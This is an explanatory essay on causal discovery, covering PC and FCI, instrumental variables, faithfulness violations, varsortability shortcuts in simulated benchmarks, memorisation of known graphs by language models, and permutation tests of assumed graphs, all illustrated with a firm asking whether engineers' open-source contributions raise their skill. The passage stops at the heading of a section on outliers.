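More observational data would not help us distinguish the chain A → B → C, the fork A ← B → C and the reversed chain A ← B ← C, because all three graphs can produce the same distributions. The chain generates a case with probability P(a)P(b | a)P(c | b). Since P(a)P(b | a) = P(b)P(a | b), this equals P(b)P(a | b)P(c | b), which is the fork's probability for the same case. Reversing the other arrow in the same way gives the reversed chain. In the collider A → B ← C, holding B fixed creates a dependence between A and C instead of removing one, so we can distinguish it from the other three graphs with enough data.

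*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) works out the effect of an intervention in a linear version of these three graphs. In the chain, where each unit of A adds b to B and each unit of B adds c to C, raising A by one unit raises C by bc. In the other two graphs, raising A does not change C.

Verma and Pearl showed in 1990 that two acyclic graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same unshielded colliders, which are colliders A → B ← C with no edge between A and C. Independence tests can therefore narrow the graph down only to an equivalence class. Analysts draw the class as one graph, with arrows where all its members agree on the direction and plain lines elsewhere. X → Y and Y → X have the same skeleton and no colliders, so their class is drawn as a single plain line.

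### The PC algorithm on four variables

The PC algorithm is a standard way to infer an equivalence class of graphs from independence tests. It requires the Markov assumption, that each variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. It also requires faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data follows from the graph, and causal sufficiency, meaning that every common cause of two recorded variables is also recorded.

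Suppose the firm also records W, how freely an engineer's team lets its staff publish code, and V, how much free time the engineer's commute leaves. In the true graph, both affect contributions (W → X and V → X), and contributions affect skill (X → Y). With enough data for the tests to make no errors, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables, six in all.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent, either outright or given some of the others. V and W are independent outright. V and Y are independent given X, and so are W and Y. This leaves V – X, W – X and X – Y.
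3. Look for unshielded colliders. V and W both touch X but not each other, and they were independent without X being held fixed. X must therefore be a collider between them, so V → X ← W.
4. Orient whatever follows. If Y → X were true, X would also be a collider between W and Y, and holding X fixed would have made them dependent. It made them independent, so X → Y.

The firm has learned from passive records that contributions cause skill. The standard example in Zhang and Spirtes (2003), *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, is a graph of the same shape, chosen because it is the only member of its equivalence class.

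Spirtes and Zhang (2014) point out in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* that, if the tests make no errors, the lines that survive step 2 are correct under the Markov assumption alone. Removing a line, however, requires the faithfulness assumption.

An algorithm that infers a causal graph from independences can get an arrow backwards when two effects cancel. Suppose each unit of contribution teaches an engineer 0.6 units of skill but displaces mentoring that would have taught the same amount. Contributions and skill are then uncorrelated, so the algorithm removes the line between them. It then treats mentoring as a collider, a common effect of contributions and skill, and concludes that skill causes mentoring when mentoring causes skill. *Identifiability of Causal Graphs using Functional Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues,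 2012) cites this kind of faithfulness violation as one that data cannot reveal, since the wrong graph fits the independences perfectly.

### Allowing for hidden common causes

Causal sufficiency is hard to believe in the hiring example, because the firm probably has no record of free evenings. Suppose free evenings affect both contributions (X) and skill (Y), and contributing doesn't improve skill. W and V are then independent of Y, but become dependent on it when the analyst holds X fixed. PC therefore points every edge at X into X, including Y → X, although skill has no effect on contributions. A firm that relied on this graph would be right not to push contributions, but it would overlook free time, which would raise both contributions and skill.

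The FCI algorithm (fast causal inference) drops the assumption that the records include every common cause. It returns a partial ancestral graph, in which each end of an edge has one of three marks. An arrowhead at a variable means that it does not cause the variable at the other end, a tail means that it does, and a circle means that the independences do not determine which. In this example, FCI puts an arrowhead at contributions (X) and a circle at skill (Y). Skill may cause contributions or the two may share a hidden cause, but contributions do not cause skill, which is enough to decide against optimising the proxy.

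If contributions cause skill and there is no hidden common cause, FCI returns X → Y, as PC did. A hidden common cause of X and Y would have linked W to Y when the analyst conditioned on X, and the tests found no such link.

In the most plausible case, contributions teach something and free evenings also affect both variables. The only independence left is then between V and W. FCI puts a circle at each end of the edge between X and Y, so the firm cannot tell from the result whether to push for more contributions.

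### A known outside influence on the proxy

Prior knowledge about W can resolve this. Suppose the firm knows that W affects contributions with a coefficient of 0.5 and can affect skill only through contributions. Let W have mean 0 and variance 1, with the noise in X reduced so that the variance of X stays at 1. The correlation between X and Y remains 0.6.

If contributions (X) cause skill (Y), W moves X by 0.5 per unit and X moves Y by 0.6 per unit, so W and Y correlate at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If skill causes contributions, or free evenings cause both, W affects X but not Y, so its correlation with Y is 0.

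| Source of the 0.6 correlation | W with X | W with Y | W with Y, holding X fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy causes target | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Target causes proxy | 0.5 | 0 | −0.43 |
| Common cause | 0.5 | 0 | −0.43 |
| Staff selected on a common effect | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

The second and third rows are identical, so W cannot be used to determine whether skill causes contributions or shares a cause with them. The firm doesn't need to know this to decide whether to offer a bonus for contributing, since the bonus would fail either way. It would need to know before paying for free time, which helps only if free time is a cause of skill.

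W can also be used to calculate the effect of X on Y. Dividing W's correlation with Y by its correlation with X gives the effect in these standard units, 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Economists call W an instrument, and the calculation works even in the mixed case that FCI can't resolve. If contributions add only 0.2 per unit and free evenings account for the rest of the correlation between X and Y, then W and Y correlate at 0.1, and the effect is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. Raising everyone's score to 2 would then raise average skill by 0.4, compared with the forecast of 1.2.

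A variable downstream of the target is much less useful. If salary depends only on skill, then contributions and salary are independent given skill, whether or not free evenings affect both contributions and skill. Ni uses a graph of this shape to show that a chain-like pattern of independences does not make a fitted coefficient causal.

The instrument has to satisfy four conditions, and the team's publishing policy could fail any of them.

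- W must affect the proxy. A policy that nobody follows gives no information.
- W must not share a cause with the target. Well-run companies may both publish their code and hire better engineers.
- W must have no route to the target except through the proxy. Engineers on open teams may learn from outsiders' comments on their code even if they contribute no more than anyone else.
- Entry into the data must not depend on the proxy and the target together.

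A small direct effect of the policy on skill biases the estimate more when the instrument is weak. If the policy raises contributions by 0.5 and directly adds 0.05 to skill, the estimated effect of contributions on skill is too high by 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1. If the policy raised contributions by only 0.05, the error would be 1, which is larger than the effect itself.

The fourth condition fails in the last row of the table. Contributions and skill are unrelated in the profession, but the firm keeps people whose skill matches their record. Among the staff, W correlates with skill at 0.3, exactly as if contributions caused skill, and no test on W, X and Y would distinguish the two cases. Adding a second outside influence, V, could reveal the selection. If V also correlates with X at 0.5 among the staff, and V and W are unrelated in the profession, the same selection gives V and W a correlation of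 −0.15 in the firm's records. That correlation would be 0 if contributions caused skill and nobody had selected the staff.

### Weak arrows

So far every test has given the right answer. With real samples, an analyst who finds no significant correlation may have found independence or may have too few cases. The standard approximation for the number of cases needed to detect a correlation r, with 80% power and a 5% two-sided test, is

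n ≈ (2.8 / artanh r)² + 3

The required sample is about 85 cases for r = 0.3 and about 8,700 for r = 0.03. The publishing policy (W) and skill (Y) would correlate at 0.03 if the policy moved contributions by only 0.05 per unit, even if contributions raised skill by 0.6. With 200 engineers, the test would detect that correlation about 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false alarm rate, so the firm would usually conclude, wrongly, that contributions don't teach anything.

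Weak arrows also make the PC algorithm less reliable, because each error affects later steps. If the commute has only a slight effect on contributions, the algorithm may remove the line between V and X. Without that line, the algorithm finds no collider at X and can't orient the line between X and Y, even if contributions have a large effect on skill.

A procedure is pointwise consistent if, for any fixed truth, its chance of error goes to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if a single sample size can bound the chance of error for every possible truth. An analyst can know how many cases are enough only if the procedure is uniformly consistent. PC is pointwise consistent under its assumptions, given suitable tests. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) proved in *Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* that no procedure is uniformly consistent under the Markov and faithfulness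 assumptions alone when the causal order is unknown, even if there are no hidden common causes. Zhang and Spirtes explain that this result holds even for procedures that may answer "no conclusion", except those that always give that answer.

The proof relies on pairs of distributions that are almost identical but have different causal effects. The firm's example has such a pair. In the chain W → X → Y, with effects of 0.5 and 0.6, pushing contributions works. A rival structure is

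Y := 0.3W + noise, and X := 0.49Y + 0.35W + noise

with the noise again chosen to give each variable a variance of 1. Here the publishing policy affects skill directly, and contributions have no effect on it. With the exact coefficients, 0.45/0.91 and 0.32/0.91, the rival would reproduce the chain's distribution perfectly. Faithfulness would rule it out, because the independence of W and Y given X would then be a numerical coincidence.

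Rounding the coefficients to two decimals removes the coincidence, so faithfulness no longer excludes the rival. But the correlation between W and Y given X is only 0.006, and detecting it would take over 200,000 cases. Less rounding gives a closer rival, so no sample size is enough to rule out every such rival.

### How common near-violations are

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellations have probability zero if the strengths of the arrows come from a continuous distribution. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) investigates how often near-cancellations occur. It calls a distribution λ-strong-faithful if every correlation or partial correlation that the graph does not force to zero is larger than λ in absolute value.

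The simulations used random graphs with linear effects and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, nearly all distributions violated the condition at λ = 0.1, about 90% did at λ = 0.01, and about 70% did at λ = 0.001. By the formula above, a single test needs about 78,000 cases to detect a correlation of 0.01, and around nine out of ten of these fairly simple graphs had at least one relevant correlation smaller than that.

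Weak arrows explain only some of these violations. When Uhler and colleagues kept all coefficients well away from zero, violations became much rarer in trees, where only one route connects any two variables, but hardly changed in graphs whose skeletons have many loops. In those graphs, two strong routes between the same variables can still nearly cancel, as direct learning and lost mentoring did.

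These percentages depend on the uniform distribution of coefficients, which nobody has shown to be typical of real systems. They also count every possible test. PC performs only some of these tests, but restricting the count reduced the problem only slightly. The difficulty goes away if the analyst knows the causal order and has recorded all common causes. Uhler and colleagues note that it is then enough to test whether each coefficient is zero. A firm that can rule out an effect of skill on contributions therefore has much of the information it needs before running any algorithm.

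*Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) reports that near-violations of faithfulness limit the accuracy of even flexible neural-network methods on nonlinear data and slow their convergence, and that these near-violations become more common as graphs get larger and denser. The data came from randomly initialised neural networks, and the paper calls for evaluation on real data.

Conditional independence is also difficult to test. For normal variables, a partial correlation is enough. In general, the analyst has to compare engineers with the same contribution score, but if the score is continuous, no two engineers have exactly the same value. The test therefore has to pool engineers with similar scores, which requires an assumption about how smoothly the other variables change with the score. Ni credits Shah and Peters (2020) with establishing limits on what a test can do without such restrictions,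 and with developing a test that works under some of them.

### How many graphs remain

Even perfect conditional independence tests can only narrow the structure to an equivalence class of graphs, whose size depends on the kind of graph. For small acyclic graphs drawn uniformly at random, earlier enumerations found an average of fewer than four graphs per class. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, point out that a uniform draw almost always produces a dense graph, while researchers expect useful real-world graphs to be sparse. They prove that the expected class size grows exponentially with the number of variables for random graphs whose average number of neighbours stays bounded.

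The proof counts arrows that can be reversed without changing any conditional independence. An arrow from A to B can be reversed in this way if A and B have the same parents apart from A itself. A sparse graph contains many variables with no parents, each with a child that has no other parent. If 20 such pairs have no variables in common, reversing their arrows independently gives 2²⁰ equivalent graphs, more than a million. Jahn and colleagues also prove exponential growth for uniformly random graphs that allow hidden common causes or feedback loops. With hidden causes, equivalent graphs may not even have the same skeleton.

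These are averages over random graphs, and the size of a class is a poor guide to whether a proxy is safe to push. A million equivalent graphs may all contain the arrow X → Y and disagree only about variables that don't matter to the firm. With only X and Y recorded and no hidden causes, there are just two graphs, but they disagree about the one thing the firm wants to know. (How much an estimated effect can vary across a class is a matter for sensitivity analysis.)

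### Using the shape of the data

Independence tests leave much of the information in a dataset unused. If the analyst assumes something about the form of the equations relating two variables, data on those two alone can be enough to orient the arrow between them.

Peters and colleagues describe a method for inferring causal direction when the noise is additive. The analyst fits Y = f(X) + noise and checks whether the noise is independent of X, then repeats this with X and Y swapped. If only one direction passes, the analyst takes it as the causal one.

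Suppose Y := 0.6X + noise, as in the proxy-causes-target structure, but with X and the noise uniformly distributed, so that all values in a range are equally likely. To keep both variances at 1, X runs from −1.73 to 1.73 and the noise from −1.39 to 1.39. Whatever an engineer's score, their skill can differ from 0.6X by up to 1.39 in either direction. In the reverse direction, the spread of X depends on Y, so no equation of the form X = g(Y) + independent noise can fit. Among engineers with a skill of 0, contribution scores cover the whole range from −1.73 to 1.73, but at the highest possible skill, 2.42, the only possible score is 1.73. The correlation between X and Y is still 0.6, and ordinary regression would not reveal this dependence, because regression errors are always uncorrelated with the predictor.

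If the variables are normal and the relationship is a straight line, both directions fit with independent noise, so the original example was undecidable. If the true effect is a curve, assuming additive noise usually identifies the direction, even when the noise is normal. Ni also reviews the assumption that all the noise terms have the same variance, but this depends on the units. Standardising X and Y in the firm's data would remove the difference in variance that this method uses to find the direction.

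Observational data can identify the causal direction between X and Y only if the analyst restricts the form of the equations. If the analyst allows any function of the cause and an independent noise term, a model in either direction can reproduce any joint distribution of X and Y. Peters and colleagues describe three ways this restriction can fail.

- The data fit both directions, as in the linear normal case. The method should give no answer.
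- The data fit neither direction. The analyst should try another class of models.
- The data fit only the wrong direction. The method returns a wrong arrow without any warning.

They consider the last case unlikely for natural processes. But their argument assumes no hidden common causes, and a proxy can easily have one. Suppose contributions track free evenings almost perfectly, and free evenings affect skill with additive noise. Contributions then stand in for evenings in the equation, and the method concludes that contributions cause skill. A good measure of the common cause is therefore likely to be mistaken for a cause, even though increasing it doesn't change the target. The milder failures are also common with small samples. Noise that is only slightly non-normal gives little evidence about direction, and a badly fitted curve can make the correct direction fail the test.

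### Stronger and weaker forms of faithfulness

An analyst can respond to the result of Robins and colleagues by making a stronger assumption. Zhang and Spirtes prove that under λ-strong-faithfulness, with any fixed λ above zero, the usual tests recover the equivalence class with uniform consistency. The analyst can then, in principle, calculate a sufficient sample size. However, Uhler and colleagues found that this assumption was false for most of their random graphs, even with λ at 0.001.

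Zhang and Spirtes also propose a less demanding version, the k-constraint, which requires each correlation or partial correlation between two variables to be at least k times the direct effect between them. This allows weak direct effects but rules out strong ones that other paths nearly cancel. With a true effect of 0.6 and k = 0.1, for example, no relevant correlation could be below 0.06. The algorithm must also check whether the correlations it uses to orient arrows are large enough, and return "no conclusion" if they aren't.

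Spirtes and Zhang develop this idea into k-triangle-faithfulness, which focuses on triangles, sets of three variables that are all directly connected. In a triangle, an indirect effect through the third variable can nearly cancel a direct effect. For linear models with normal noise and no hidden common causes, they construct a uniformly consistent estimator of the equivalence class and the effects that the class determines, though it sometimes leaves the structure undecided. They say it is unclear whether the weaker assumption is much more likely to hold or whether the modified procedures are much more accurate. Wang (2023), in *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning*, extends the assumption beyond normal data and uses proofs and simulations to compare how often this extended assumption and strong faithfulness fail.

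The firm benefits from an algorithm that can return "no conclusion". If the algorithm had to choose an arrow, it might recommend a bonus based on a barely detectable correlation. If it abstained, the firm would have to find a stronger outside influence than W, or create one by changing the publishing policy for some teams at random.

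## Benchmarks where the true structure is known

Structure-learning methods rest on assumptions that may fail, so researchers test them on data whose causal graph they already know. They usually simulate this data with a program that draws a random graph, gives each arrow a random strength, adds noise and generates a table of cases. They then compare the graph that a method infers from the table with the original graph.

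Several scores measure how closely the learned graph matches the true one. Precision is the share of the learned graph's arrows that are correct, and recall is the share of the true arrows that the method found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of arrows that have to be added, deleted or reversed to turn the learned graph into the true one.

### A shortcut in simulated data

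The 2018 method NOTEARS and several of its successors did very well on such simulations. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) traced much of this success to a side effect of how researchers generate the data.

Take the earlier chain from publishing policy (W) to contributions (X) to skill (Y), but give each arrow a coefficient of 1 and each noise term a variance of 1:

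W := noise, X := W + noise, Y := X + noise

The variances of W, X and Y are 1, 2 and 3, because each variable has the variance of its cause plus some of its own. Sorting the variables by variance therefore gives the causal order without causal reasoning.

NOTEARS looks for the acyclic graph with the smallest total squared error when each variable is predicted from its parents. The total is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for the true chain, 3.5 for the fork W ← X → Y, and 4.17 for the reversed chain, so minimising squared error selects the true chain even though the three graphs are Markov equivalent. If the analyst first standardises the data by rescaling every variable to variance 1, all three totals are 1.83 and squared error can no longer distinguish the graphs.

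A change of units can also produce the wrong answer. If the firm marks skill out of 10 instead of 100, the variance of Y falls from 3 to 0.03. The reversed chain then has a total error of 1.20, compared with 2.01 for the true chain. The method therefore selects the reversed chain, in which skill causes contributions, and the firm would give up on a proxy that works.

Reisach and colleagues define varsortability as the share of directed paths that run from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. At 0.5, variance gives no information about the causal order. Their linear simulations with common settings averaged above 0.94. They wrote a deliberately naive method, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and then regresses each one on those before it. On the raw data it matched NOTEARS and its relative GOLEM. Standardising the data made sortnregress's ordering random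 and NOTEARS far less accurate. NOTEARS no longer recovered even the equivalence class, which is usually the most that observational data can determine.

*Composable Causality* (2026) still found this problem in its own simulated time series, where varsortability averaged 0.93. Sorting by variance reached an F1 of 0.93 on the raw data, close to the 0.99 of DYNOTEARS, a version of NOTEARS for time series. Methods that don't depend on the variables' units were unaffected.

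### Attempts to remove the shortcut

Standardising the finished data still leaves clues to the causal order. In the example, the correlation rises from 0.71 between W and X to 0.82 between X and Y, because noise makes up a smaller share of each later variable. Changing the units does not affect these correlations. Reisach and colleagues oriented simulated chains by choosing the direction in which the correlations rise. On standardised data, this rule was right for 73% of three-variable chains and 97% of ten-variable chains. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) describes a related pattern, R²-sortability. The method based on it sorts variables by the fraction of their variance that all the other variables explain, and works equally well on raw and rescaled data.

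*Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) proposes standardising each variable during the simulation, before it affects the next one. In the example, the program would divide X by √2 before generating Y, and both correlations would be 0.71. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) objects that this design keeps the ratio of a cause's coefficient to the noise between 0.5 and 2. The generator it proposes lets a variable's parents account for anything from almost none to almost all of its variance.

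Even these designs leave patterns that carry information about causal order. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) examined four schemes that hold varsortability near 0.5. Sorting variables by their number of "relatives" in the graph still tended to beat chance by a wide margin, because of how researchers generate random graphs.

*Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) questions the whole effort. It cites evidence that some real data are sortable too, and asks why researchers should remove such a pattern instead of using it. It also points out that researchers often know the order in which they measured their variables. The objection is fair for benchmarks, but time order helps only partly with a proxy. If the firm counted contributions before it tested skill, the test result cannot have caused the contributions, but free evenings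 could still have affected both.

### Scores on a wider range of systems

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) compares 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems. Of these, 1,000 have random graphs, 100 represent practical processes, such as how households respond to wildfire smoke, and 100 contain scientific formulas, such as the correction of air pressure to sea level. In the main test without interventions, each method received 1,000 rows of data per system. The control puts the variables in a random order and regresses each one on those before it.

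| Method | F1, random graphs | F1, practical processes | F1, scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-order control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GIES, a search for the best-fitting graph | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| TabCausal, a pretrained neural network | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| FoundCause, a pretrained neural network | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

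NOTEARS did no better than the control. The best method, from *FoundCause* (2026), was trained to infer graphs on large numbers of simulated causal models. A method would get an F1 of 0.62 if 38% of its arrows were wrong and it missed 38% of the true ones. On a subset of graphs with 30 variables, FoundCause scored 0.43 with 100 rows of data, 0.64 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 10,000, so adding rows beyond 1,000 helped little.

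Li and colleagues warn that a pretrained method may have seen similar simulated systems in training, in which case its score partly measures familiarity. They plan to keep adding new systems for this reason. FoundCause also did much worse on 13 real datasets, averaging an F1 of 0.21. The top scorer on those datasets, another pretrained method called CDFM, scored 0.39.

### Machines, genes and proteins

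The real datasets include recordings from the Causal Chambers, laboratory devices with some variables that a computer can set. One is a wind tunnel, and another is a light tunnel with a controllable light source, rotating polarisers and sensors for different wavelengths. The builders know how the parts affect one another, so the true graph comes from physics rather than from statistical analysis. Researchers can also check an arrow by changing a setting and reading the sensors. Few proxies come from systems understood this well, so a good score here would show that a method works on real measurements, but not that it works when relevant variables, such as free evenings, are unrecorded.

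Li and colleagues compared methods on seven datasets: the two tunnels, the Sachs protein data and four datasets from PetShop, a software system. In the shared protocol, 200 of every 1,000 rows came from interventions. TabCausal did best, with an average F1 of 0.46, but scores varied widely across datasets.

Gene-perturbation benchmarks such as CausalBench check causal graphs against biological experiments. If switching off gene A changes the activity of gene B, then A affects B. The effect may pass through other genes, so the experiment does not show that A affects B directly, and a method can identify the effect correctly but draw the wrong route. This matters little for a decision about a proxy, since the firm wants to know whether contributions raise skill by any route. The older DREAM challenges provide simulated and real gene-activity data along with reference networks, according to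 the survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026).

The Sachs data, published in 2005, contain measurements of 11 signalling proteins in single cells, and the usual reference graph has 17 arrows. Reisach and colleagues ran their methods on ten resamples of the 853 observational rows. Most did about as well as a random order or an empty graph. By structural Hamming distance (SHD), the empty graph beat most of the methods, although it misses all 17 arrows. Varsortability was only 0.57, so ordering the variables by variance, the shortcut that had worked in simulations, revealed almost nothing about the causal order.

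It is hard to tell how much of this failure is due to the methods. The survey lists the Sachs network as a benchmark with known structure, but Li and colleagues say that the published graphs for their real datasets come from experts or experiments and that nobody has independently verified them as the unique true graphs. If 3 of the 17 reference arrows pointed the wrong way, a perfect method would get an SHD of 3 and a precision of 82%. Low scores on Sachs are therefore weaker evidence against a method than low scores on the light tunnel would be.

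### Language models that propose graphs

A language model can propose a causal graph from variable names alone. Early studies reported that this beat statistical methods, but they mostly tested it on well-known published graphs. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, tested whether models such as GPT-4 had memorised these graphs. Given only a benchmark's name and variables, the model reproduced every arrow in three small graphs: Asia (a model of lung disease with eight variables), Cancer and Earthquake. On three larger graphs it scored between 0.36 and 0.49.

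They then collected four graphs that experts had published after the tested models' training cutoffs. The same recall test gave an F1 of 0 on all four. The model still had some information about how the variables were related, because it did much better on some of the graphs when a search procedure prompted it, one variable at a time, for what each variable causes. The results below use nonlinear data.

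| Method | COVID-19, respiratory (11 variables) | Alzheimer's (11) | Swedish buses (11) | COVID-19, complications (63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with a linear test | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Language model with search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| PC and language model combined | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The same search procedure had scored 0.93 on Asia. The drop to 0.56 on Alzheimer's, a graph of similar size, suggests that recall had inflated the earlier results. But the new graphs are also less certain. The Alzheimer's graph keeps any arrow that at least two of five experts drew, and the experts disagreed considerably, so the score measures agreement with their combined judgement. Nobody knows the full graph for the buses, and experts listed only some arrows that must be present and some that must be absent.

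The combined method has the best scores, but its design matters for a decision about a single proxy, because PC cannot delete an arrow that the language model proposes, even when its tests find the two variables independent. The language model also sets the arrow's direction. So if it proposed an arrow from open-source work to skill, the combined method would keep that arrow whatever the firm's records showed.

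Other studies also try to separate recall from inference. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) asked gpt-5-nano to list the arrows of five named networks. The model reproduced Asia almost perfectly and showed little or no memory of the other four. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) compared plain prompting with its own method on Child, a standard benchmark, and on a dataset its researchers had processed themselves. The gap between the two methods was smaller on Child, as one would expect if memory had helped plain prompting there.

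Hiding variable names is a limited test for memorisation, because it removes the information a model would need to infer the graph without recalling it, as well as the cues for recall. *DMCD* (2026) treats recovery of a chemical process's graph from neutral labels such as X₁ and X₂ as a sign of memorisation, but treats failure as showing only that its method needs descriptions. Together with other probes, the test gave no evidence of memorisation. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) disguised its variable names and found no link between how recognisable a network remained and how much the language model improved the result. However, another language model rated recognisability, and the paper calls its audit inconclusive.

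Recall has some value, as Srivastava and colleagues point out, because a scientist building a graph can use established facts wherever they come from. But the firm's question about its own engineers is closer to the new graphs than to Asia.

### Equal scores, opposite verdicts

Most of these scores average over all the arrows in a graph, but a firm deciding whether to push contributions needs to know about one effect. In the earlier chain W → X → Y with coefficients of 1, two methods might each get one arrow backwards.

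The table includes the structural intervention distance (SID), which Reisach and colleagues report alongside SHD. SID counts the ordered pairs of variables for which adjusting for the first variable's parents in the learned graph gives the wrong effect of the first on the second. Three variables make six ordered pairs.

| Learned graph | Correct arrows | SHD | SID | Predicted rise in Y when the firm raises X by 1 (truth: 1) |
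|---|---|---|---|---|
| W ← X → Y | 1 of 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| W → X ← Y | 1 of 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The two graphs have identical precision, recall, SHD and SID, but the first supports pushing contributions and the second rules it out. The first is wrong about the publishing policy, which doesn't affect this decision. Only the error in the predicted effect of X on Y distinguishes the two graphs.

The decisive mistake is easier to miss in a large graph. A method that reverses the arrow from contributions to skill but gets the other 49 arrows right still has 98% precision and recall.

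*CausalProfiler* (2025) offers a more suitable test. It generates a causal model, data and a specific causal question, and calculates the true answer from the model. A firm could simulate systems that resemble its own, ask each time whether raising the proxy raises the target, and count how often a method answers correctly.

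## Testing an assumed graph against data

The graph behind a decision often comes from a person rather than an algorithm. A manager who knows the engineers draws a few arrows, and the firm wants to know whether its records contradict them. Data can refute the graph but can't prove it, because other graphs may fit just as well.

### The independences a graph implies

Suppose the manager draws the earlier four-variable graph, in which commute (V) and publishing policy (W) affect contributions (X), and contributions affect skill (Y). Applying the Markov assumption to each variable gives the three independences that the PC algorithm used earlier: V and W are independent, and each is independent of Y given X.

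The independences a causal graph implies come from its missing arrows. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies none, so an analyst who adds arrows to be cautious also makes the graph harder to refute.

The table shows what the firm would find under four possible truths. V and W each correlate with X at 0.5, and X correlates with Y at 0.6, as before.

| True structure | V with W | V with Y, given X | W with Y, given X | Effect on skill of one more unit of contributions |
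|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the manager drew it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Skill causes contributions | 0 | −0.43 | −0.43 | 0 |
| Contributions teach a little, and free evenings explain the rest | 0 | −0.29 | −0.29 | 0.2 |
| Contributions teach, and open teams also teach directly | 0 | −0.07 | 0.22 | 0.5 |

Detecting the −0.43 would take about 40 engineers, and detecting the −0.29 about 90. But the manager's graph is wrong in each of the last three rows, and pushing contributions still raises skill in two of them. A failed test therefore shows that the graph is missing something, not that the proxy is unsafe to push.

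A true graph can also fail some of its tests. With three independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, and large graphs can imply thousands of independences. The real error rates may be higher. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, point out that no general-purpose test of conditional independence keeps its stated error rate for every distribution. In their simulations, the rate depended on how many variables the test held fixed. A count of failed tests is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline.

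### Comparing the graph with shuffled versions

Eulig and colleagues get a baseline by moving the variable names around on the same diagram. Their test has five steps.

1. Test every independence that the graph implies, and count the failures.
2. Shuffle the names. The shuffled graph has the same shape, so it implies equally many independences and holds equally many variables fixed in each. False alarms should be about as common as before.
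3. Count the failures for the shuffled graph, and repeat for many shuffles. The simulations used 1,000.
4. Find the share of shuffles that have no more failures than the original graph. If this share is above 5%, the original does not fit clearly better than a random relabelling, and the test rejects it.
5. Find the share of shuffles that are Markov equivalent to the original. If this share is above 5%, the graph was too unspecific for the test to reject it in the first place.

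The manager's graph fails at step 5. Its four variable names can be arranged in 24 ways, and two of these (8.3%) give the same graph, because swapping commute and policy changes nothing. The graph is therefore too small to test at the 5% level. Adding salary as an effect of skill alone gives 120 arrangements, of which two (1.7%) still match, so the five-variable graph is specific enough to test.

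Suppose this five-variable graph has the decisive arrow backwards, and skill really causes contributions. The test checks seven claims, counting the independence of commute and policy twice, once from each side. With error-free tests, two of the seven fail, and both say that skill is independent of another variable given contributions. Only 4 of the 120 possible relabellings of the variables (3.3%) do as well. The wrong graph passes because most relabellings do much worse. The firm would have learned more by looking at which two claims failed.

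Eulig and colleagues found that many graphs fail to do "better than random", though they acknowledge that this may seem a low bar. They simulated experts who knew the arrows among some of the variables and guessed the rest. On graphs with 10 to 30 variables, the test rejected the experts' graphs at the 1% level when the experts knew the arrows among 60% of the variables or fewer, and it did not reject the true graphs. When they instead corrupted individual arrows, the test rejected graphs reliably once the number of errors reached one and a half times the number of true arrows, but graphs with fewer errors could pass.

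They also tried three real datasets that have an accepted graph.

| Data | Cases | Implied independences that failed | Share of shuffles that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sachs proteins | 853 cells | 8% | 3.1% |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 398 models | 50% | about 0% |
| Response times in a cloud application | 432 time averages | 22% | about 0% |

All three graphs fit the data well compared with their shuffled versions, although anyone who expected only 5% of the tests to fail would have rejected them. The comparison supports the graphs, but a graph can fit better than its shuffled versions even when half of its implications fail, and the experts who drew it may still have missed something important.

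On the protein data, the graphs from NOTEARS and CAM did not clearly do better than their shuffled versions, while a graph from LiNGAM did. Eulig and colleagues advise caution when testing graphs that algorithms produce, because many algorithms use independences to build the graph. Only independences that the algorithm did not use, directly or indirectly, can be evidence for the graph.

### When there is nothing to test

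The original example has only two variables, contributions and skill. An arrow between them implies no independences, whichever way it points, so no independence test can check the graph. Both ways of assigning the two names to the nodes give Markov equivalent graphs, so the share in step 5 is 100%.

Outside knowledge can get around this. Eulig and colleagues consider a variable Z that is known not to be an effect of any of the other variables but is associated with all of them. They prove that, if the records include every common cause and faithfulness holds, X is an unconfounded cause of Y exactly when X and Y are dependent and Z is independent of Y given X. The publishing policy could serve as Z, but the firm has to know from a source other than the data that neither contributions nor skill affects it.

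### Outliers with a known origin

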